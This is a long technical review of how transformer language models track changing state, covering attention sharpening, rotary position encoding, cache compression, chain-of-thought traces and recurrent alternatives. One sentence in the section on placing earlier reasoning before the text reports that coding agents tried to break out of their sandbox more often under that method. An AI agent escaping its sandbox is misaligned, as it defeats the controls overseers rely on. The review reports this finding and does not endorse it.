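One remedy is to sharpen attention by multiplying all scores by a number greater than 1, which widens the gaps between them. Veličković and colleagues tested this on a small model with one attention head, trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Without sharpening, its accuracy was 98.6% for 16 items, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384. Sharpening the scores whenever attention was spread out raised accuracy only to 57.7% for 1,024 items and 14.0% for 16,384. With more items, a wrong one is more likely to have the highest score, and sharpening then gives that item even more weight. The method worked better when the model could adapt to it, as when Gemma 2B was fine-tuned with sharpening in place and improved on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks.

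The proof assumes a limit on how much the model sharpens its scores. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) removes that limit by multiplying the scores by $s \ln n$, where the model learns $s$. If the right token leads by $g$ before the multiplication, its weight becomes

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + n \cdot n^{-sg}} = \frac{1}{1 + n^{1 - sg}}.$$

As the text grows, this approaches 1 if $sg > 1$ and 0 if $sg < 1$. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified model, $\ln n$ is the critical rate at which to increase sharpening. If sharpening grows more slowly, all tokens' vectors collapse to one direction, and if it grows faster, the tokens stop exchanging information.

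Real scores are less uniform than in that model. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) counts the tokens $N(t)$ whose scores lie within $t$ of the highest, including the highest. The sharpening a head needs is on the order of the largest value of $\ln N(t)/t$. This is about 1.2 for 100,000 irrelevant tokens 10 points below the top, and about 2.0 for fifty old values of the same variable only 2 points below. By this measure, a short text with many outdated values can be harder to read than a very long text about other things.

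No single rule for the factor suited both models tested. Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, predicted longer texts best when the factor grew like $(\ln n)^2$ to $(\ln n)^{2.5}$. In a 124-million-parameter model trained from scratch, the learned factors grew roughly like $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

Sharpening attention helps with retrieval. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that scalable softmax improved the recovery of a hidden passkey with almost every position encoding it tested. Such tests place one right answer among mostly irrelevant filler. When the alternatives are earlier states of the same object, the head must also score the right state above them for sharpening to help.

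### The flip-flop task

In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested about the simplest kind of memory, which holds a single bit. They trained transformers on strings of instructions, each followed by a bit. The model must write the bit after "w" to memory, ignore the bit after "i", and after "r" give the bit most recently written. After the string "w 0 i 1 i 0 r", the next symbol must be 0.

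Each string had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions. In training, about 80% of the instructions were ignores, and the rest were split evenly between reads and writes. The test strings followed the same rules but had different proportions of the three instructions.

| Strings | Ignore instructions | Writes per string, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | about 26 |
| Sparse test | 98% | 3 to 4 |
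| Dense test | 10% | about 115 |

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers with different sizes and settings. The transformers could look perfect on new strings like those in training, yet they made occasional errors on both tests. The errors varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, and even between checkpoints of one run. A one-layer LSTM, an older recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training data. An LSTM can keep the bit in its state until the next write, whereas a transformer has to find the latest write again at every read.

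Dilution can explain errors on sparse strings, where the last write is often far back among hundreds of ignored symbols. It explains errors on dense strings poorly, because there the correct write is usually very close but follows over a hundred earlier writes. Training the models to attend more sharply cut errors by up to a factor of ten but did not eliminate them, and some sharpened heads attended strongly to the wrong write.

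In principle, a two-layer transformer can avoid these errors. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data reduced them far more than any other change tested, and 6 of 25 runs with this data made no detectable errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that similar glitches cause some of large language models' factual errors, but their experiments don't test this. They did find that language models of that time with around 10 billion parameters made rare read errors, which became more frequent in longer strings.

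### Distances beyond the training range

Attention also depends on how far apart two tokens are. The rotations of queries and keys described in the first section are known as rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each vector into $h$ pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. The score of a key at distance $m$ is

$$S(m) = \sum_{n=0}^{h-1} r_n \cos(m\,\omega_n + \phi_n), \qquad \omega_n = B^{-n/h},$$

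where $r_n$ and $\phi_n$ depend on the content of the two tokens and $B$ is a constant. Because each term rises and falls, a token's score doesn't have to decline steadily with distance, as *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) points out.

In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) report that with 64 pairs and Llama 3's constant of 500,000, the fastest pair completes 5,215 turns over 32,768 tokens and the slowest completes about a hundredth of one. By the same formula, 22 of the 64 pairs don't complete a single turn. According to *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), heads that match content rely on these slow pairs because distance affects those pairs least.

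The slow pairs are also the ones that reach unfamiliar angles in longer texts. Suppose a pair turns by 90 degrees over the longest distance seen in training. For a matching key, the pair's term in the attention score falls from 1 to 0 over that distance. At twice the distance it reaches −1, so a match lowers the score. The key is still in the cache, but a query may no longer attend to it.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) tested models with half a billion parameters on contexts twice as long as those used in training. In three separate tasks, the models had to retrieve planted facts for several keys, planted facts for one key among many, and all the planted facts for a single key.

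| Position encoding | Several keys | One key among many | All facts for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unchanged | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RoPE slowed down with YaRN | 17.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% |
| Removed late in training | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

YaRN is a common method that slows the rotations so that a longer text fits into the range of angles used in training. A model using YaRN still predicted ordinary text well, but its results closely matched those of a model given only the most recent part of the text. Good next-word prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model can use distant facts. Gelberg and colleagues explain that slowing the rotations also shifts the angles that content-matching heads depend on.

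Developers normally train a model on longer texts after such a change, but these models got no such training. The zeros therefore apply to distances a model never trained on, not to every long prompt.

Position can also cause problems within the training range. Wu and colleagues describe two. In *semantic reversal*, a query scores one key above another at a short distance, but the order flips when both keys are further away. In *positional insensitivity*, moving a key by one token barely changes its score, so a head can't distinguish neighbouring positions. Fast pairs make positions easier to distinguish but also make reversals more likely. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no balance of fast and slow pairs avoids both problems for a given comparison of two keys beyond some length. The proof doesn't set a maximum length for the model, because a model has many heads,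 each with its own balance.

Across 49 long-text settings, reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversal, and tasks with many similar keys were relatively more prone to insensitivity. Strengthening or weakening the fast pairs in selected heads raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama-3.1-8B. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the search picked its best candidates using the same examples on which the gains were measured. In more than a third of the settings, even the best candidate did not improve accuracy.

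A model can fail in either way when asked about a current state, because it has to match the right object and then choose the later of two similar statements. The order-of-mention signals described earlier may help with the second step, since they are part of the tokens' vectors and don't depend on the rotation alone.

### Length effects when the answer depends on a state

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), the best-known paper on length, showed that models of that time used a relevant passage less reliably when it was in the middle of a long prompt than at either end. *Jet-Long* (2026) treats this bias as separate from dilution. The bias may also be separate from the weak order signal in the middle of entity lists, which depended more on the number of entities than on the length of the text.

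Bansal and colleagues ran a test closer to state tracking, using logs of bank transactions. Each line gives an account's balance before and after an operation, and one line contains an error. For example, an outdated balance may overwrite a newer one, which the model can detect only by comparing the line with earlier ones. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on logs of 25 to 500 operations, or hundreds to roughly ten thousand tokens. Accuracy fell sharply as the log grew. Letting the model reason in writing first helped with short logs but hardly at all with long ones.

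They attribute the decline to dilution, but a longer log also contains more correct lines that the model could flag by mistake. If the model had a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct line, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 11% of logs with 25 operations and 92% of those with 500, even if attention worked equally well in both.

A second experiment is better evidence that the models failed to read what they had stored. Bansal and colleagues kept the cached keys and values fixed and trained only the matrices that produce queries, for a few steps, on short passages from the same text. This improved accuracy on the logs more than written reasoning did with the same amount of computation. On parts of two benchmarks with real documents, Qwen3-4B gained 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on average. Because the cache did not change, it must have contained information that the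 original queries did not retrieve. Some of the gain could also have come from exposing the query matrices to the text during training.

Length alone is not always a problem for recent models. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave complete answers to most of Zhou and colleagues' questions about changing facts, in histories of up to about 80,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 failed on the warehouse and software logs, but those logs combined length with long chains of handoffs, so we can't tell which caused the errors. One could separate the two by adding unrelated text between the operations and changing nothing else.

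### What compression removes

Serving software can shrink the cache in several ways, and each loses something different.

| Method | What it removes | What a later token can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | Keys and values of selected tokens | The remaining tokens, including anything they copied earlier |
| Sliding window | Everything beyond a fixed distance, in some or all layers | Recent tokens, and older ones in layers without a window |
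| Quantization | Precision of the stored numbers | Every token, with small errors |
| Merging | Differences between the merged tokens | An average |
| Selective reading | Nothing, since it only skips entries | The full cache, if a later query selects other entries |

Eviction software often has to choose which tokens to drop from the cache before the question arrives. A rule that keeps the tokens with the most attention so far can drop the ones that describe a box's contents before anyone asks about that box. Keeping only the newest entry for each person can also fail, because an earlier move may still determine where an object is, as in Zhou and colleagues' texts about people carrying things.

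With sliding-window attention, later tokens can carry information forward after the original tokens have left the window, but each step forward requires another layer. If all 32 layers of a model had a window of 128 tokens, a fact could travel at most about 4,000 tokens. Imposing a window on a model trained without one is much more disruptive than using one in a model trained with it, such as Gemma 3.

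Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 to 4 bits would reduce the 16 GiB cache of Llama-3.1-8B at maximum length to a little over 4 GiB. Rounding errors in the keys change the attention scores, and an error of 0.3 in a token's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 1.35. This is harmless if the current value's score is 2 higher than the old one's, but it can reverse their order if the difference is only 0.2. Quantization should therefore do the most damage where the scores of old and new values are already close.

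Merging cached keys by averaging them can also cancel part of their content, because the keys have already been rotated according to their positions. If two keys have the same content but a pair of numbers in one points in the opposite direction to the same pair in the other, that pair averages to zero. Wu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Addressable Memory for Video World Models*, which studies models that generate video of a world the user can explore. They avoid it by undoing the rotations, averaging the keys, and rotating the result to a position within the training range.

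Another version keeps selected old frames whole and gives them familiar positions in the same way. Without retraining, this improved the models' ability to recreate a revisited scene by 19.5%. The baseline was a sliding window that had dropped the old frames, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the positions from the effect of keeping the frames.

### Full-cache errors and compression errors

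Comparing a compressed cache with a full one on the same texts shows which errors the compression causes. *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention* (Szilvasy, Faysse et al., 2026) compares two versions of an 8.1-billion-parameter model in this way. One kept the full cache. In the other, a small network predicted how useful each key and value would be later. This version always kept the entries for the latest 128 tokens, but kept older ones only if their predicted usefulness was above a threshold. Both versions continued training from the same partly trained model, so the second could adapt to the pruning.

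The table gives average scores on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks with long texts.

| Text length (tokens) | Full cache | Pruned cache | Older entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.842 | 0.840 | 18.8% |
| 8,000 | 0.793 | 0.786 | 17.5% |
| 16,000 | 0.750 | 0.748 | 17.0% |
| 32,000 | 0.635 | 0.610 | 17.5% |

Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, the model's performance with the full cache fell by 0.207. Pruning lowered it by another 0.025 at the longest length, so most of the decline did not come from compression. Some of the drop may have occurred because the training data contained no tasks of this kind and the model saw texts of 32,000 tokens only in the last part of its training.

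On the simplest task, finding one planted sentence, both versions scored 1.000 at every length, even though the pruned one kept only 5% to 7% of the older entries. Such a test would miss both the decline with length and the extra loss from pruning. RULER also includes a task on chains of variable assignments, but an average over 13 tasks can't show how pruning affects performance on that task.

Accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell only slightly. On GSM8k, a set of school-level mathematics problems, it was 29.2% with the full cache and 28.7% with only 18.7% of the older entries. On the programming test HumanEval Plus, it fell from 28.0% to 26.2%, a difference of three problems out of 164. However, these prompts are short, and the model solved fewer than a third of the problems even with the full cache.

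Szilvasy and colleagues found no sudden point of failure as they pruned more. In a model with 2.9 billion parameters, keeping about 26% of the older cache entries raised the prediction error by 0.07%, and performance remained strong when around 10% were kept. They contrast this with methods that prune the cache of an already trained model, whose quality often drops sharply beyond moderate compression. They attribute the drop to the model never having learned to work without the missing entries. MEMENTO's models also had a chance to adapt, because they were trained to continue from the cached vectors of their own summaries.

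To find the cause of a wrong answer, one can rerun the same prompt with a full, unquantized cache. If the error disappears, compression caused it. If it remains, one can cut the text down to the sentences that determine the state. If the model then answers correctly, this suggests that length or distraction caused the error. If it still answers wrongly, this suggests that it failed to track the state. Users of a commercial service usually can't do the first test, because the provider controls the cache.

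## Writing state out as tokens, and recurrent alternatives

When a model has to follow more changes than its layers can handle, it can write down each intermediate state as it goes. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and many current models produce one before they answer.

Suppose a 32-layer model works out the order of three cups after one swap and writes "green, red, blue". It computed that result in its upper layers, but it reads the written words back in at the first layer, so all 32 layers are available for the second swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. An answer after $T$ written tokens can depend on up to $32 \times (T+1)$ layers applied in sequence, compared with 32 for a direct answer.

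In the earlier example with eight swaps, the model would write the order after each swap, ending with "blue, red, green". To write the sixth order, it needs only the fifth (blue, green, red) and the sixth swap (positions 1 and 2), which give green, blue, red. The eighth step is no harder than the first, and the model needs no scan. However, it writes 24 words instead of three, it has to find the right swap in the list each time, and one wrong order makes the later ones wrong too.

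### How many written steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer gains from a given number of written tokens. Let $\mathrm{CoT}(t)$ be the yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with $t$ written tokens on an input of $n$ tokens. $\mathrm{TIME}(t)$ contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t$ steps. Then

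$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2),$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. A transformer can therefore imitate one step of the machine with each token it writes.

| Written tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
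| About $n$ | Every finite automaton, including rearrangements of five objects |
| About $n^2$ | Also whether a route exists in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of written tokens helps. But repeating a block of layers about $\log n$ times is enough to simulate any finite automaton on an input of length $n$. Each repetition updates the vectors at every position, while a written token adds computation at only one.

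The constructions use a slightly generalised form of normalisation and idealised attention, which spreads all its weight evenly over the best-matching tokens. They also fix the number of written tokens in advance, whereas a language model has to determine when to stop. The models in the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) fix the number in advance too.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable $r(n) \ge n$, where $n is the input length, and any $\varepsilon > 0$, transformers can solve some problems with $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ written steps but not with $r(n)$. The proof needs no unproved assumption, unlike the claim that transformers can't track five objects directly. Earlier results imply a gap only between $t$ and $t^9$ steps. The paper narrows this gap by padding inputs with filler tokens, which makes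 the same number of steps a slower-growing function of input length. The argument doesn't work for fewer than $n$ steps.

### What a trained model does between written states

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on the three 60-state tasks from Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal's work on state-space models. Each text lists all the changes and then the state after each one. The transformer that wrote these states learned all three tasks almost perfectly, on texts with up to 100 times as many changes as the model had layers.

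An ordinary transformer failed on longer sequences. A transformer with looped layers, a recurrent variant, and a transformer with pause tokens (extra tokens without content) handled somewhat longer sequences than the ordinary one, but they also failed as length increased. Pause tokens give the model extra positions to compute in, but they don't return a result to the first layer.

Activation patching showed that the feed-forward layers do most of the computation of the next state, while some attention heads fetch the next change from the list. Each next state can be reached from 60 of the 3,600 combinations of current state and change. Many neurons in the late layers are active only on the 60 combinations that lead to one particular state. Zhang and colleagues could match 90% of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer to a state this way, and 39% of the neurons two layers below it.

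They also found that histories leading to the same state activate almost the same neurons, and take this as evidence that the model contains the automaton. But the model has to write the state as its next token, so any neuron that promotes a particular token would show this pattern. These neurons account for how the model computes a single transition, while the written token carries the state from one step to the next.

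Experiments with wrong states in the text support this. Errors in older states had almost no effect on the next prediction. When the latest state was wrong, accuracy fell to 1.7%, about the same as guessing among 60 states. Training on texts with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retrained model finds the correct state in the vectors of the preceding step, where it computed that state before the wrong token appeared. This requires the state to be present below the last layer, because later tokens can't attend to that layer's output. The model could also go back to the last correct state and apply two changes at once.

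Models can learn such larger steps. When the training texts omitted some states, linear probes at a single position could read the next state and the two after it, each at a higher layer than the one before. A model can therefore write out some states and compute others internally.

Writing out the states didn't make the model reliable on longer inputs. After training on up to 20 changes, it got 99% of sequences right at 20 changes, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and none at 30, while an LSTM was right every time. The transition is the same at any length, so the model probably fails at finding the right change in a list longer than those it was trained on.

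### Errors in execution traces

Much larger models also make errors when they copy the next change. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested CWM, an open-weight model that Meta trained to simulate Python programs. CWM writes each command as the program would execute it, followed by the values of the variables.

In one test, programs ran 8 to 128 commands, each rearranging the values of five variables. With 64 or more commands, CWM never got the final values right. It often wrote a command that wasn't in the program at that point, then gave the correct result for that wrong command. In a three-variable example, it replaced "b, a, c" with "c, a, b".

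When Rahmani supplied the correct commands, CWM's accuracy stayed at about 90% even for the longest programs. The description of this test also mentions inserting the correct state after each command. If this was done, the result shows that CWM can make single updates, but not that it can carry a state through 128 of them. GPT-5's accuracy fell quickly on the same task, but its prompt asked for the final values without explanation, so the result doesn't show how well it would do if it wrote out every state.

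CWM also had trouble with strings. It was always right about chains of five functions on numbers, lists and several other data types, but it was right about only 25% of the chains on strings. It got single string functions right about 95% of the time, so if its errors were independent, it would get about 79% of the chains right. Rewriting failed programs, for example so that the trace shows the intermediate values, raised accuracy only to 28%. Rahmani attributes the problem to tokenization. The same characters can be a separate token in one string and part of a longer token in another, which makes them hard for the model to find.

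The traces are also long, because a loop adds another set of values with every iteration. On CruxEval, a benchmark of 800 short programs, CWM was right on 85%. Six of its errors came from traces that exceeded the limit of 32,000 tokens, and 17 from losing track in a loop.

### Putting earlier reasoning before the text

Reasoning at the end of a long prompt can't change the vectors the model has already computed for that prompt. *Trace as State* (Zou and Tang, 2026) therefore had models read the text again with their own earlier reasoning placed before it.

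The argument starts with a processor that has limited memory and reads a list of changes once. If it gets the starting state before the changes, it only has to store the current state, but if it gets the starting state afterward, it may have to store the outcome for every possible start. With $S$ possible states, this can increase the memory needed from $\log_2 S$ to $S \log_2 S$ bits, or from 2 to 8 bits for four states. The increase doesn't always occur. Three cups, for example, have six states and only six possible combined changes, so the memory needed is the same in either order. The argument only motivates the experiment, because a transformer keeps its whole cache and can read it again.

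Zou and Tang ran three models from 2026 five times on each problem and collected the reasoning traces, up to 50,000 characters per run. They then gave each model the problem again, with all five traces either before or after the long text and the question always last. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the tasks. In the first two tasks, the text is a long list of links in a graph, and the model has to find either all the nodes that link directly to a given node (its parents) or those reached by a breadth-first search.

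| Task | Model | First reading | Traces after the text | Traces before the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 29.2 | 43.0 | 81.8 |
| Parents | Qwen 3.7 Max | 60.8 | 71.0 | 96.4 |
| Parents | GLM-5.2 | 66.4 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Breadth-first search | DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 31.6 | 41.8 | 58.8 |
| Breadth-first search | Qwen 3.7 Max | 60.0 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Breadth-first search | GLM-5.2 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 63.4 |
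| Questions about a novel | DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 60.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Questions about a novel | Qwen 3.7 Max | 37.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Questions about a novel | GLM-5.2 | 43.0 | 65.0 | 66.0 |

Placing the traces first was better in 26 of 27 comparisons across all tasks and measures, but on the novel the difference is only one or two answers out of 100. The largest gains are on the parents task, which doesn't involve a chain of updates. The model has to pick out the links to one node, and this is easier if it has the node's name while reading the list. Just repeating the question before the text raised DeepSeek's score on this task from 29.2% to 53.0%. Traces from other problems lowered it to 14.2%, so the content of the traces matters.

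With the traces after the text, DeepSeek scored 43.0% on the parents task, about the same as with the traces and no text (43.8%). When the traces were next to the question, the model may have relied on its old reasoning and largely ignored the text. Moving the traces could change both the vectors for the text and what the model attends to when it answers, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

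The method needs at least one full run before the final one. It also puts new text before the long text, so the software can't reuse the long text's cached vectors. Zou and Tang also report that coding agents tried to break out of the sandbox more often when using the method.

### State that the conversation doesn't contain

In a number-guessing game, the model has to stick to a choice it doesn't reveal. In the transcript in the first section, Gemini 3 (Fast) contradicted its own answers. Mozer and colleagues also show a game with Gemini 3 Thinking, which wrote in its reasoning that it had chosen 42. It correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower" again.

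Mozer and colleagues say the number was still in the model's input, in which case its answer didn't follow the written state. But Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, point out that standard chat interfaces delete the reasoning after each turn. If that happened in this game, the model no longer had the number.

Baldelli and colleagues prove that a model can't keep a secret choice if it receives only the public conversation. Suppose a game of Hangman has reached "ca_", and the secret word could be "cat" or "car". If the player guesses T, the right reply depends on the word. But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the model's reply probabilities are the same too.

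The proof assumes that the same conversation could occur with either word. It would not apply to a model that always derived the same word from the opening message, and such a model could hold the word in its cached vectors without writing it. Whether models do this is an empirical question.

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 20 to 235 billion parameters on Hangman and on a game in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others whether a given candidate was the secret. A game counted as consistent if the model confirmed only the secret it had revealed and had not given it away earlier. The table shows the range across the four models, with 50 games for each.

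| What the model receives each turn | Hangman | Patient with an illness |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Conversation and short private notes, rewritten each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The first row shows that these models rarely kept a consistent choice without writing it down. In the other two rows, Qwen3-32B scored lowest on the patient game, but it tended to reveal the illness during the conversation, so its scores don't measure only forgetting. Keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as many tokens as keeping the notes, which were usually under 100 tokens.

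Models can also fail in ordinary conversations when users reveal a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models on six tasks, giving the instructions all at once or over several turns. The models performed 39% worse on average when the instructions were spread over several turns, mainly because they became less reliable. Laban and colleagues conclude that models don't recover after making a mistake. The models' earlier answers remain in the context, much like the wrong states in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

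In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, rather than to a lack of ability. They report that a method aimed at this mismatch significantly reduced the loss in a range of models. The 39% is an average for models from 2025 or earlier, and it reflects misunderstandings as well as failures to track state.

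### Returning results without words

Some architectures send results from late layers back to earlier ones as vectors instead of words. Mozer and colleagues favour this approach and call it a "cop out" to write down inferences that people make automatically, such as whether Fred drove to a riverbank or a financial bank. A vector can also carry far more information than one token.

The main difficulty with recurrent designs is training. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel if the text already contains the intermediate states. A network that feeds results from its late layers back into its early ones, such as Fan and colleagues' feedback design, loses this parallelism. The table compares the main designs, and every row except the last follows Mozer and colleagues' analysis.

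| Design | What it does | Dependent updates | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped layers | Runs each token through the same layers several times | Limited by the number of loops | Parallel across tokens, with more computation per token |
| Block recurrence | Passes a state from one block of tokens to the next | Unlimited across blocks | One block after another |
| Full feedback | Sends late-layer results to early layers at the next token | Unlimited | One token after another |
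| Latent thoughts | Feeds the last vector back as input several times before the next token | Unlimited in some designs | Several passes in sequence |
| Cache rewriting | Changes stored keys and values at intervals | Unlimited in principle | One reasoning step after another |

Zhang and colleagues' results fit the first row, because looped layers only delayed the failure. Mozer and colleagues' comparison is theoretical, so it doesn't show which designs with unlimited updates would learn to track states well. To save computation, they suggest training a standard transformer in parallel first and adding recurrence later.

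Oomerjee and colleagues do something similar in their Bottlenecked Transformer. They train an ordinary model on written solutions to maths problems, then freeze it and train a second, small transformer to edit its cache. This cache processor runs each time the model writes a line break. It rewrites the keys and values of the latest reasoning step and of the 32 older entries that step attended to most, so an old token's vectors can still change.

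The processor has a separate block for each layer, which reads and rewrites only that layer's entries, so it can't send a result from layer 20 directly to layer 1. But it can replace an old state with a new one in the same layer, as a recurrent network does, so the number of updates need not depend on depth. Training doesn't directly teach it to maintain a state over many steps, because the error signal reaches back only one reasoning step.

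Oomerjee and colleagues tested this with four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The Bottlenecked Transformer had the best or joint best score in 24 of the 28 pairings of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on simple word problems, where Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.6%. On another set of school-level problems, Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 70.3% to 71.9%.

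In these comparisons, the new design had an extra round of training for its processor. When both versions of Llama-3.2-1B had the same number of rounds, the processor still helped in most comparisons on four benchmarks, but ordinary training was usually better on the harder MATH problems. The processor mainly changed the values and left the keys almost unchanged, so it affected what the cache stores more than how later tokens retrieve it.

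The same study also tested a version of latent thoughts that fed 16 vectors back into the model after the question. It usually did worse than ordinary training, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the school-level problems fell from 70.3% to 4.0%. The models had only one round of fine-tuning to adapt to this unfamiliar input, so the result is weak evidence against latent thoughts in general. None of these benchmarks tests long chains of updates, which are the main reason to add recurrence.
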